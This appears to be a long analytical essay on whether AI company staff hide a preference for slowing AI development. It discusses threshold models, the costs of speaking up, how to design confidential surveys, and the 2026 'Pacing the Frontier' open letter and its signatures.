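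Asking people afterward doesn't reliably reveal what they preferred at the time. Kuran notes that officials who served a fallen regime have a strong incentive to say they did so only to avoid reprisals, and that after elections more people claim to have voted for the winner than actually did. If governments eventually impose a slower pace on AI development, many developers will probably say they wanted it all along, whether or not they did.

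Kurzman (2011), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, argues that participants in the Iranian Revolution were confused and acted largely on their best guesses about what others would do, and that those guesses could change quickly and unpredictably. An explanation written afterward implies that someone who knew the causes in time would have expected the result. But if the participants' intentions kept changing, there may have been no settled set of thresholds for anyone to know.

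Saxonberg mentions a weak defense of threshold models, that we should judge them by whether they give a reasonable account of how events unfolded. Such an account is easy to come up with after the event. Simulations can do a little more, because they can show that the theory is coherent. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2020) used them to test Kuran's model and to study what makes cascades more or less likely. But simulations can't show that the staff of a particular company are hiding anything.

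It is better to measure private views before anything happens. In 1989 Kuran pointed to work at Germany's Allensbach Institute on detecting changes in private preferences and the pressures that keep people from stating them. Researchers could ask a random half of an AI company's staff for their views anonymously and the other half under their names. If the two halves gave the same answers, and people believed the promise of anonymity, preference falsification would be a poor explanation for the company's silence.

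Even good measurements wouldn't reveal when a cascade will start. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, Kuran (1995) expects revolutions to keep surprising people. In his interview with Mounk, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, he gives the example of the Tunisian street vendor whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. Tens of others had done the same without starting a revolution. Publishing a measurement can also change what it measures, as Kuran recognized. News that a group is close to a cascade might start one or lead those in charge to prevent it.

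### Are hidden views the real ones?

A cascade can change people's views as well as uncover them. Someone may join because other people's protests made her notice problems she had overlooked. Rasmusen adds that people sometimes follow others whose judgment they trust, as when a group in a Korean restaurant lets one person choose the dishes. Once most people have joined, some will join only because holding out has become awkward. The first few signatures on a statement on pacing are therefore better evidence of what the signers already wanted than the last few are.

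Sunstein objects to treating private preferences as true and public ones as false. People form their private views under social influence too, and what they say in public may be closer to what they think is right on reflection. A researcher might vote for speed in a secret ballot because she owns shares in her company, but argue for pacing in public because she thinks her shares shouldn't decide the matter. A confidential survey would find that she opposes pacing. That would accurately describe what she would choose without penalty, but it would be a poor guide to how she would vote if she had to defend her choice.

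Shares therefore add to the cost of speaking up if she could forfeit them by doing so, because she then has a reason to hide a preference she already has. If a slowdown would make the shares less valuable, that gives her a reason to oppose slowing down, but it isn't a cost of speaking up.

### What speaking up costs at AI companies

The best-documented cost of speaking up comes from the contracts employees are asked to sign when they leave. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused, and said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

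After the report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Within days, the company released former employees from the promise unless it bound both sides, and said it was removing the clause from its standard departure paperwork. If Altman's statement was accurate, the clause could keep people silent without being enforced, as long as they believed OpenAI might enforce it.

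In June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees, nearly all from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks. The timing fits Kuran's view that people speak up when doing so becomes less risky, as Iranians did after the Shah eased repression. But this is only one case, and Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had refused OpenAI's non-disparagement terms while they were still in force.

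Staff on work visas who lose their jobs may also have to leave the country. Since 2017, US rules have generally given holders of the H-1B visa, which many engineers use, up to 60 days after their employment ends to find a new sponsor or make other arrangements. Being on such a visa makes dismissal more harmful without making it more likely. An engineer in this position may wait to speak until so many colleagues have spoken that the company could hardly dismiss them all. It is not known how many AI staff keep quiet because of this risk.

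Press rules mainly affect the few employees who give interviews. In a 2025 online debate about whether staff should publicly call for a halt to AI development, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind gave his own impression of how such rules work, without quoting a policy. He thought someone who casually told podcast audiences that the race was insane would probably lose permission to speak to the media. Dismissal would become a real possibility only if the person repeatedly defied instructions on prominent shows. He also wrote that company communications departments often require the right to edit a podcast, and that listeners shouldn't assume employees are fully speaking their minds.

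The social penalties for speaking up appear to differ from company to company. In the same debate, a former OpenAI employee remembered being vaguely afraid to speak publicly while he worked there, though in hindsight he often couldn't name anything concrete he should have feared. An Anthropic employee said that voicing such views inside the company didn't carry much of a penalty, but didn't expect that to be true elsewhere. An OpenAI employee who opposed a pause still defended a colleague's freedom to argue for one. These accounts came from people willing to discuss the matter in public, so they probably understate the penalties for everyone else.

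An employee who calls for a slower pace in general terms is probably safer since four rival chief executives endorsed one in September 2026. Saying that her own company should slow down more than its chief executive proposes may still be risky. Speaking up first can also hurt someone even if her view later becomes respectable. In his interview with Mounk, Kuran says that early critics of pandemic school closures got little credit even after many of their opponents came to agree with them. He blames polarization for this, so the effect may be weaker among colleagues who still largely trust one another.

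### The argument for working quietly from inside

Some staff who worry about AI's dangers stay quiet in public because they think they can do more good that way. The Google DeepMind researcher made this case at length. He expected to reduce risk mainly through his research and by persuading particular people at the company to use safer methods. If safety staff embarrassed the company, senior figures might see them as troublemakers and stop listening to their colleagues too. The benefit would be a few more voices in a debate where famous scientists were already warning about AI. He also disagreed that a halt was politically feasible, and warned against assuming that people who didn't call for one had been corrupted.

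He still suggested speaking up inside the company, by writing a memo and sharing it widely or by posting frightening examples of AI behavior in popular internal channels. One of the strongest critics of public silence agreed that, for a researcher with little public profile, sincerely trying to change a company's culture from within is probably even better than speaking publicly.

The critics' main reply was that if the people who build AI never say they would prefer everyone to stop, policymakers will reasonably conclude that the situation is under control. The former OpenAI employee added that most people inside companies base their actions on what others will tolerate rather than on their own beliefs. He thought that quiet persuasion does little over the long run and may strengthen the taboo.

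Under threshold models, both sides could be right. A researcher may accomplish more by staying quiet when everyone else is quiet. But her silence also keeps the share of people speaking up a little lower, so some colleagues don't reach the threshold at which they would speak up too. If a thousand people make the same sensible choice, each may keep some influence, but none learns how many others would have joined them.

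Speaking openly inside a company is also less useful when a preference depends on what rivals do. Employees can't learn what people at OpenAI think from a memo at Google DeepMind. The Anthropic employee in the 2025 debate, who worked on making models more capable, was in this position. The employee would likely have favored slowing AI progress by a factor of five to ten, and would probably have quit if large fractions of staff at other companies had felt similarly and would have acted on it. Open discussion inside Anthropic could not have shown whether staff at other companies met that condition.

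How much public speech can achieve also depends on what the speakers ask for. The Google DeepMind researcher said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees of frontier developers publicly asked for everyone, themselves included, to be shut down. Many times that number signed *Pacing the Frontier* the following year, but they weren't asking for a halt, so he may well have been right about the stronger demand. A milder request can attract many more people than a call for a halt, so an employee who stays quiet because she expects almost no one to join her should consider which request she has in mind.

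The case for staying quiet is strongest for people who can point to decisions they have changed and who would lose access by going public. It is weaker for those who are saving their influence for later, because they may keep finding reasons to wait. Neither group has much reason to refuse a truly confidential survey, since answering it wouldn't embarrass the company or use up goodwill.

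## Surveying staff in confidence

Some employees who would never sign an open letter might answer a confidential survey. Several surveys in 2025 and 2026 asked AI researchers or "AI workers" about the pace of development, but none of those described here gives the share of a frontier developer's staff who favor pacing. That would take a new survey, and the existing ones show several ways a new one could go wrong.

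### What existing surveys asked, and whom

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes an October survey of AI workers by the marketing agency Movchan. Of those surveyed, 82% said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity. The survey also found that 72% would support a memorandum to pause AI capability work. We would expect these results if many staff were hiding a preference for caution. But the 82% would also include an engineer who kept quiet about an inflated accuracy score, and many AI workers have never worked for a frontier developer.

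Researchers in general are easier to reach than company staff. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. That majority combines two different positions, and would include Amodei even though he rejects stopping. In an earlier survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% supported it, but the opponents could include people who are happy with today's pace.

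Worrying about AI is also different from wanting to slow it down. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet 15.6% wanted progress to be much faster, about three times as many as wanted it much slower, and 27% were content with the current pace, according to The Decoder. These answers are now three years old and mostly reflect the views of academic authors. At the time, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' suspicions that funders who worry about extinction had influenced how AI Impacts framed its questions.

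Researchers express less alarm when they can name their own concerns. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analyzed open-ended answers from nearly 4,000 researchers. Malicious use was the most common concern, at only 10.6%, and most respondents were not preoccupied with apocalypse. In a survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that those who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. A survey's average can therefore depend heavily on how many safety researchers it includes.

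Surveying academics is a poor substitute for surveying company staff. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, only seven of whom worked at a frontier developer at the time. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier developers. Twenty of the interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the group split over whether regulators should set red lines.

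AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for employee protections in AI, runs the survey that comes closest to covering the right population. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and AIWI plans to publish a report. However, its questions are about raising concerns and what stops people from doing so. The results could show that staff are afraid to speak without showing how many want a slower pace.

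### Choosing whom to ask

Frontier developers employ lawyers and salespeople as well as researchers, but readers may take a result for "staff" to mean the people who train the models. It would be clearer to survey everyone who builds, tests or secures models, and to report safety teams separately.

If the organizers just post a link, the people most motivated to answer will skew the result. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 400 favor pacing. If 30% of those 400 answer but only 15% of the other 600 do, the survey gets 120 responses from supporters and 90 from everyone else. It would show 57% support, although actual support is 40%. The error would be just as large at a bigger company with the same level of support and the same response rates.

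Some companies also supply more volunteers than others. Of the 1,134 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by July 28, 533 worked at Anthropic and only 62 at Meta. If a survey of frontier staff drew a similar mix and pooled the answers, almost half of them would come from Anthropic employees.

A random sample of 300 people, with a serious effort to get nearly all of them to answer, is usually better than an open invitation to 1,000. Suppose 240 of the 300 answer and 96 of them favor pacing, which is 40%. Whatever the other 60 think, the share in the sample is between 32% and 52%. If 200 of the 1,000 answer an open invitation and 80 favor pacing, that is also 40%, but the share among all 1,000 staff could be anywhere from 8% to 88%.

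Getting 80% of people to respond will be hard. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and 25 (14%) agreed, although a 40-to-60-minute interview is a much bigger request than a five-minute questionnaire. Drawing a random sample also requires a staff list, which usually means getting the company's help. The AI evaluation group METR (2026) has surveyed people about how much AI speeds up their work, and calls surveys cheap and straightforward to run inside major AI companies. A company might be less welcoming to questions about whether it should slow down. If it refuses to help, the organizers will have to rely on volunteers, and should publish a range like the one above along with their result.

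### Verifying employment without learning names

The employer shouldn't hold the survey answers. A university is a better choice because it has an ethics board and no stake in the result. AIWI developed its survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it.

Whoever holds the data needs to know that respondents work at the company. Emailing a personal link to every work address would establish that, but it would also connect respondents' names to their answers, and the employer may be able to see who received or opened the message. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a conditional pledge that would begin with a survey, acknowledges that there may be no risk-free way to authenticate a work address.

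AIWI tries to confirm that respondents are insiders without asking for their names. It recruits through channels where it has some idea who will respond, includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and looks for contradictory or suspicious responses. A recent ex-employee could probably pass these checks. AIWI also promises "no metadata collection" but says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This conflict may have a harmless explanation, but a nervous engineer who notices it could reasonably close the page.

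A cryptographic technique called a blind signature offers stronger protection. It works like an envelope lined with carbon paper:

1. An employee writes a long random number on a slip of paper and seals it in the envelope.
2. A verifier checks her staff badge and signs the outside. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip, but the verifier never sees the number.
3. She takes out the slip at home and enters the signed number on a survey site run by a separate organization, which accepts each number once.

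In practice, software does the same thing with mathematics instead of paper. The survey site can confirm that a verified employee answered, but not which one. Even if the two organizations later compared their records, they couldn't match names to answers unless the timing revealed who had answered. If the verifier checked only one badge on Tuesday and one response arrived that night, it would be easy to guess whose it was. The site should therefore open only after the verifier has checked everybody.

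The verifier still knows who took part, and an employer who found out might see that as disloyal. One remedy is to put the questions about pacing in a general survey about working with AI, much like METR's, so that taking part doesn't reveal a person's views. It also helps if managers encourage everyone to take part, and if staff answer on their own devices and networks, as AIWI recommends.

### Questions for each position on caution

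Small changes in a survey question's wording can produce very different results. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026 that each worded the question differently. The share of adults who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. Answers to questions about tiny probabilities are even more sensitive to wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* mentions an earlier survey on existential risk in which a change of wording moved people's estimates by a factor of 750,000.

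*Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, an online forum poll, had separate options for pausing in one country and for pausing only if everyone does. A survey of company staff could similarly ask people whether they agree or disagree with each of these statements, with an option for "don't know":

| Position | Statement |
|---|---|
| Going faster | My company should develop more capable models faster than it does now. |
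| Preparing to slow down | Governments should develop the tools needed to slow AI development, whether or not anyone uses them soon. |
| Slowing together | For the next 12 months, my company should halve the computing power it spends on developing more capable models if these companies also did so and outside inspectors confirmed it: [named rivals]. |
| Slowing alone | My company should do this even if none of those companies did. |
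| Stopping | All of these companies, including mine, should stop training more capable models until governments agree that it is safe to continue. |

Someone who supports slowing down together but not alone has a conditional preference. Organizers could give a random half of respondents a list of rivals that includes leading Chinese developers, to see whether support depends on China joining. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests surveying experts in both the United States and China about risks and remedies. According to the paper, the answers would probably include many contradictions but, hopefully, also some unexpected common ground.

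The survey should also ask people to guess how many of their colleagues will agree with the statement about slowing together. Organizers have to report these guesses separately from people's own views. The critique of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel objects that the institute asked panelists what other panelists would say, then presented the answers, including a 28% chance of slow progress, as the experts' own forecasts. If staff guess that 30% of their colleagues favor pacing, a careless headline could say that 30% of AI staff favor pacing, even if most of them do.

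A survey's invitation can bias its results. James-Hartree (2026), in *[Research Request] "Prestige Tax"*, asked junior staff at AI safety organizations to answer a survey about staying silent, and told them in the same post that 85% of employees in an earlier study had withheld important information from supervisors. Readers who speak up freely might well decide the survey wasn't meant for them.

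### Protecting people who don't trust the survey

Some employees won't trust any promise of anonymity. Randomized response and list experiments still protect them, because each answer reveals little about the person who gave it, even if someone learns who that was.

In randomized response, each person privately tosses a coin before answering a yes-or-no question. If it lands heads, she says yes regardless of her view, and if it lands tails, she answers truthfully. If *p* is the share of people whose true answer is yes, the share who say yes will be about

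*Y* = 1/2 + *p*/2, so *p* = 2*Y* − 1.

Each employee flips a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 70% say yes, the estimated share whose true answer is yes is 40%. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes came from the coin. Employees should use their own coins, because a survey site that tossed one for them could record the result.

But anyone who says no has revealed her view, since the rules never require people to say no. And someone who is afraid of looking like a supporter may say no even after tossing heads. If a tenth of the people who toss heads do this, *Y* falls from 70% to 65% and the estimate drops from 40% to 30%. Using a die instead makes both answers ambiguous. For example, people could say yes on a 1, no on a 6, and tell the truth on any other number.

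A list experiment never asks for a yes or no. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with:

- I prefer working from home to working in the office.
- I prefer working in the office to working from home.
- I have changed teams in the past year.
- Our internal documentation is easy to search.

The other half see the same four statements plus the sensitive one, about slowing down together. Suppose 500 people see four statements and agree with 2.1 on average, while another 500 see all five and agree with 2.5. The groups should otherwise be alike, so the extra 0.4 comes from the sensitive statement, and an estimated 40% of people agree with it.

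This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.12,

or about 12 percentage points either way. A direct question to all 1,000 people would have a margin of about 3 points. The table compares the methods when the true share is 40%, assuming a random sample from a large population and honest answers.

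| Method | Margin with 1,000 answers | Margin with 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 3 points | 7 points |
| Randomized response with a coin | 6 points | 13 points |
| List experiment | 12 points | 28 points |

If 200 people at a company answered a list experiment and it estimated support at 40%, the result would be compatible with anything from 12% to 68%, so it couldn't distinguish a small minority from a two-thirds majority. This would be true even if those 200 people were the company's entire staff. A direct question would then have no sampling error, but the list estimate could still be off by about 27 points because it depends on which employees were randomly assigned to each group.

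The choice of harmless statements can help a little. The list includes two about working from home because hardly anyone will agree with both, which reduces the spread in people's totals. If the standard deviation fell to 0.7, the margin with 200 answers would shrink to 19 points. The pair also makes it unlikely that anyone will agree with all five statements, which would reveal her answer to the sensitive one.

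List experiments are more useful for checking whether people answer direct questions honestly. The 500 people who saw only the harmless statements could then answer the sensitive question directly. If 25% of them said yes while the list experiment gave an estimate of 40%, some staff were probably hiding their views even in a confidential survey. The margin of error on that difference is about 13 points, so this 15-point gap would be only just convincing. With 200 people in total across both groups, the gap would have to be almost 30 points.

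A single company with a few hundred respondents should therefore rely on direct questions and focus on providing anonymity that staff can trust. A list experiment makes more sense in a survey of several companies, provided that the organizers don't use it to estimate results for each company separately.

Neither technique corrects for who chooses to respond. If people who favor pacing are twice as likely to answer as everyone else, both methods will protect respondents' confidentiality but overstate support for pacing among staff as a whole.

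### What to publish

The organizers should publish the exact wording of every question, how many people they invited, and how many answered each question. GovAI's *New Survey*, an older survey of experts on what AI companies should do, is a good model. It gives the full statements and the number of people behind each percentage, and it told participants which companies "AGI labs" referred to.

Results for small groups can expose individuals. If a survey reports that all five members of a team favor pacing, their manager knows what each of them thinks. A minimum group size of, say, 20 prevents this, but people can also work out a small group's answers by subtraction. Suppose a report says that 81 of 120 respondents at a company favor pacing, and that 75 of the 114 outside the safety team do. Subtracting shows that all six respondents on the safety team favor pacing. Organizers therefore have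 to check every combination of published figures, including those from earlier rounds of the survey. They should also leave out written comments, because colleagues may recognize one another's phrasing.

It is harder to decide whether to publish results for each company. AIWI tells respondents that it won't compare or rank companies, so they can't help or hurt their employer by slanting their answers. That is sensible for a survey about raising concerns. But people who would slow down only if their rivals also slowed down need to know what staff at those particular rivals think, and they can't learn that from an industry-wide average.

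## Writing and launching a joint public statement

A confidential survey can measure how many staff favor pacing, but an open letter shows which of them are willing to say so openly. The letter creates common knowledge because everyone who reads it sees who signed, and the signers see one another's names.

The organizers of *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 28, had to decide how much to ask for, how to collect signatures, whether to include executives, and whether people could sign anonymously. These decisions affect what a signature reveals about the signer.

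### How much to ask for

*Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun human control. It says that society "may need the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers ask only that the US government support international work on tools for pacing AI development.

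Mowshowitz thinks the wording explains much of the support. The signers ask for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. They refer to pacing, which sounds milder than a pause or a shutdown, and they don't say how bad the worst outcome could be. An employee could therefore sign without deciding how large the danger is. He thinks the organizers could not have strengthened the text without losing signers.

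Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt, called the statement progress but said it played down the danger. The signers open by writing that a better future "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%, and that a bridge would be closed immediately if its engineers disagreed like that. He suggested writing that society may need the option to stop "before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also strongly preferred that version, but thought many signers would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it.

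Nobody seems to have tested how much the strength of a statement affects the number of staff who would sign it. Before a launch, organizers could show one draft to a random half of a small group of staff and a stronger draft to the other half, then ask everyone whether they would sign the draft they saw.

Soares also objected that the phrase "address emerging risks" has two meanings. Readers may think of models that break out of test environments, while signers may have in mind AI that replaces humanity. This is a serious problem for a letter meant to reveal preferences, because people who read the same words differently can see that many others signed, but not what those others want.

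*Pacing the Frontier* lists the comments that 70 signers had left by the evening of July 28. They show that people with many different views can sign the same request.

| Signer | View expressed in the comment |
|---|---|
| David Clyde, OpenAI | Is afraid of every path he sees without a negotiated slowdown in the near future |
| Luke Bennett, Anthropic | Sees nothing to lose from slowing down collectively |
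| Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | Doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option to slow |
| Dylan Moore, OpenAI | Opposes slowing down while competitors continue to advance |
| Grace Atwood, Anthropic | Wants more effort on safety research, not slower research |
| Danny Sawyer, Google | Thinks careless pacing could do more harm than good, so any attempt should be planned |

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and that they don't want a pause. Like Amodei, they may still want to go more slowly, but we can't assume they all support a slowdown.

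A mild letter can also leave stronger views hidden. Suppose that at a company of 1,000 people, 600 would sign a request to prepare the tools, 250 would sign a call for all the leading companies to slow down together, and 40 would sign a call to stop. One engineer would sign the call to slow down if she knew 100 others would too. Seeing 600 names under the first request doesn't tell her whether they would.

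Organizers could get around this by asking each signer to tick the strongest statement they accept from a list, then publishing the count for each statement. Opponents might quote only the 40, and some people might refuse to sign anything that appears beside a call to stop.

News coverage doesn't always preserve careful wording either. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI. If someone signed only to keep the option of a slowdown open, her relatives, and perhaps her manager, may then think she asked for one. People who expect this will see a mild letter as riskier to sign than its wording suggests.

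The best-known earlier letter asked for much more. In March 2023, prominent researchers and technology leaders called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog* names Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the signers. Because anyone could sign, the number of signatures was weak evidence of what the staff of frontier developers wanted. Musk's own signature was also hard to interpret. He had just founded xAI without announcing it, as AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out, so a pause would also have held back his new company's rivals.

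### Collecting signatures before the launch

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They gathered the first signatures privately. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that on the morning of July 28 there was only talk of a petition going around the companies. By the afternoon the statement was public, with more than 1,100 names.

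The organizers don't appear to have said how they approached people, how long it took or how many declined. The number who declined would be especially useful. If they asked 1,500 people and 1,134 signed, most agreed. If they asked 15,000, most either disagreed or didn't care enough to reply.

Publishing all the names at once protects early signers. When a website shows each name as it arrives, the first ten signers are exposed until others join them, which may never happen. With *Pacing the Frontier*, even the most hesitant early signers first appeared in public alongside more than a thousand others. The first people to sign in private still had to trust the organizers not to publish a short, embarrassing list. Organizers can reassure early signers by promising to keep the names secret until enough people have signed.

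The list grew quickly after the launch, then more slowly. It had 1,134 names on July 28 and 1,224 the next day. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported 1,293 on the morning of July 30, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 on August 2. The later total of 1,386 is only 22% above the number at launch.

The slow growth is some evidence against there being a large group of staff who were waiting only for others to sign first. Anyone prepared to sign once 1,000 people had done so could have signed on July 29, and only a few hundred did. But the organizers may already have reached most such people privately and told them how many had signed. The slow growth also doesn't measure how many staff would sign a stronger letter, or how many would be too afraid of their own manager to sign, however many strangers did.

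### When executives sign

Unusually senior people signed the statement, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. By July 30 the signatories also included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. Altman and Hassabis were not among the prominent names at the top of the launch-day list. Mowshowitz thought SpaceXAI was the only company conspicuously absent.

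A company with no signatories is a bigger problem than a low total number of signatures. If an Anthropic engineer would accept a slowdown only if every close rival joined, she would learn nothing new from another 200 signatures at Anthropic, but she would learn something from 20 at SpaceXAI.

Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic said its research on self-improving AI pointed to the same need. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, while Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) credits OpenAI researchers with that role.

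When a company's leaders support a statement, signing is safer for employees, but each signature is harder to interpret. If the chief executive has signed, an employee may sign because she agrees, because it is now safe to say so, or because people on her team would notice if she didn't. Signing for either of the first two reasons reveals a preference for caution, but someone without that preference could sign for the third. If OpenAI's leaders did help write the text, OpenAI signatures are a poor guide to what staff would say against their leaders' wishes.

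One solution is to let ordinary staff sign for a week before inviting executives, and to publish how many signed during that week. The organizers would learn how many people were willing to sign without visible approval from executives, and could still add the famous names before the launch.

Letting people sign as individuals can also reveal disagreement that company statements hide. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Meta's chief scientist signed the same day that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Days earlier, Meta, OpenAI and several other companies had backed a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Companies signed that letter, so readers couldn't tell how many employees agreed.

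### Why a missing signature reveals little

Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening of July 28. Trask counted signers by searching the statement's website and took headcounts from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
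| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The LinkedIn figures are rough because they depend on what people write in their profiles. They can include people who have left and miss people who have no profile. They also count salespeople and recruiters along with engineers, although some salespeople and recruiters signed too. If only 3,000 of OpenAI's staff build, test or secure models, and 300 of its 350 signers are among them, then 10% of that group would have signed, three times the share in the table.

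The Google figure is the least reliable. The total of 10,219 seems to cover only Google DeepMind staff, but the signers came from across Google, including its cloud business. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) puts the staff of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at nearly 200,000. If all of them were eligible to sign, about 0.1% did.

But even an exact count wouldn't tell us what the other 90% or more think. Someone who didn't sign may disagree, but she may also have been on vacation, fear her manager, dislike petitions or find the request too weak. If nobody signs without agreeing, and the organizers reach supporters and opponents equally well, then

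share who sign = share reached × share who agree × share of supporters reached who sign.

The 3.3% of OpenAI staff who signed could reflect very different levels of support for the statement. If the organizers reached 20% of staff and a third of the supporters they reached signed, about half of the staff agree with it. If they reached 80% of staff and half of the supporters they reached signed, only about 8% agree.

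The gap between companies is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's share is three times OpenAI's, which might mean that its staff are more worried about the pace, or only that more of them heard about the letter and felt safe signing it. In February, almost 400 Google employees signed an open letter about military AI, twice as many as had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by its launch. Perhaps they cared more about military use than about pace, or perhaps the February organizers reached more of them.

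The signatures show that at least 350 people at OpenAI were willing to ask the government to prepare for pacing. Many of them were senior, and Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4% of the biggest names at the companies signed.

Not signing can reveal more when nearly everyone else signs. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless he returned, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Anyone who didn't sign had probably heard about the letter and decided against it. But the signatures on such a letter are weaker evidence of what people believe, because some will sign to avoid standing out. OpenAI staff also owned equity that could be worth millions if the company stayed on its commercial path, which gave them a reason to sign that had nothing to do with Altman.

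### Anonymous signatures and proof of employment

People are more likely to sign a risky letter if they can do so anonymously. Of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six were anonymous, including all four who worked at OpenAI at the time. Two years later, 272 of the 330 OpenAI employees on the launch-day list of *Pacing the Frontier* gave their names. They had much less to fear, since their company backed the statement and they were asking something of the government rather than their employer.

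The letter that Google and OpenAI staff signed in February 2026, *We Will Not Be Divided*, was more confrontational. The Pentagon wanted to use AI for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, and Anthropic had refused. The signers asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse too. They accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against each other, and wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as Axios reported. When the letter had just over 450 signatures, about half were anonymous, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic*. The total later reached nearly a thousand.

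| Letter | Request | Signers | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn* (2024) | AI companies should not forbid criticism over risks | 13 | 46% |
| *We Will Not Be Divided* (February 2026) | Google and OpenAI should refuse the Pentagon's demands | More than 450, later nearly 1,000 | About half, at the first count |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | The US government should support tools for pacing | 1,134 at launch | 24% |

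In these three cases, more people hid their names when making demands of AI companies. Three letters are too few to establish a pattern, but organizers asking a company to slow down will probably need to offer anonymity more than those asking a government to prepare.

In the launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, 35% of Google's signers were anonymous, compared with 24% of Anthropic's and 18% of OpenAI's and Meta's. Only 62 people at Meta signed, and those most afraid of signing may not have signed at all, so these figures don't show that staff at Meta felt safer than staff at Google.

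Anonymous signatures are less useful for persuading colleagues, because an engineer can't tell whether one belongs to somebody she respects. But they are better evidence of sincerity in one way, because signing anonymously doesn't improve a person's standing at a company like Anthropic, where praising caution in public can. Anthropic's 128 anonymous signers probably weren't motivated by a wish to look good.

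Readers will give anonymous signatures little weight unless somebody has checked that they come from real employees. False signatures got onto the 2023 pause letter in its first days. The Center for AI Safety built a system to confirm work email addresses before it launched a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that year, and still had to publish names in batches as it checked them. The organizers of *We Will Not Be Divided*, who said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group, verified every signer as a current employee, including those who stayed anonymous. An outside organizer can keep names from an employer, but signers still have to trust the organizer not to leak them. Blind signatures would remove most of that risk but make sign-up more complicated.

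Some people also want an option between a full name and no name, such as a pseudonym. An OpenAI employee known online as roon is listed under that pseudonym, though he said he had signed with his real name and the organizers thought the pseudonym was cooler. The change was harmless in his case, but organizers should ask before changing how a name appears, because a nervous signer needs to know exactly what readers will see.

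### China, bad faith and protecting incumbents

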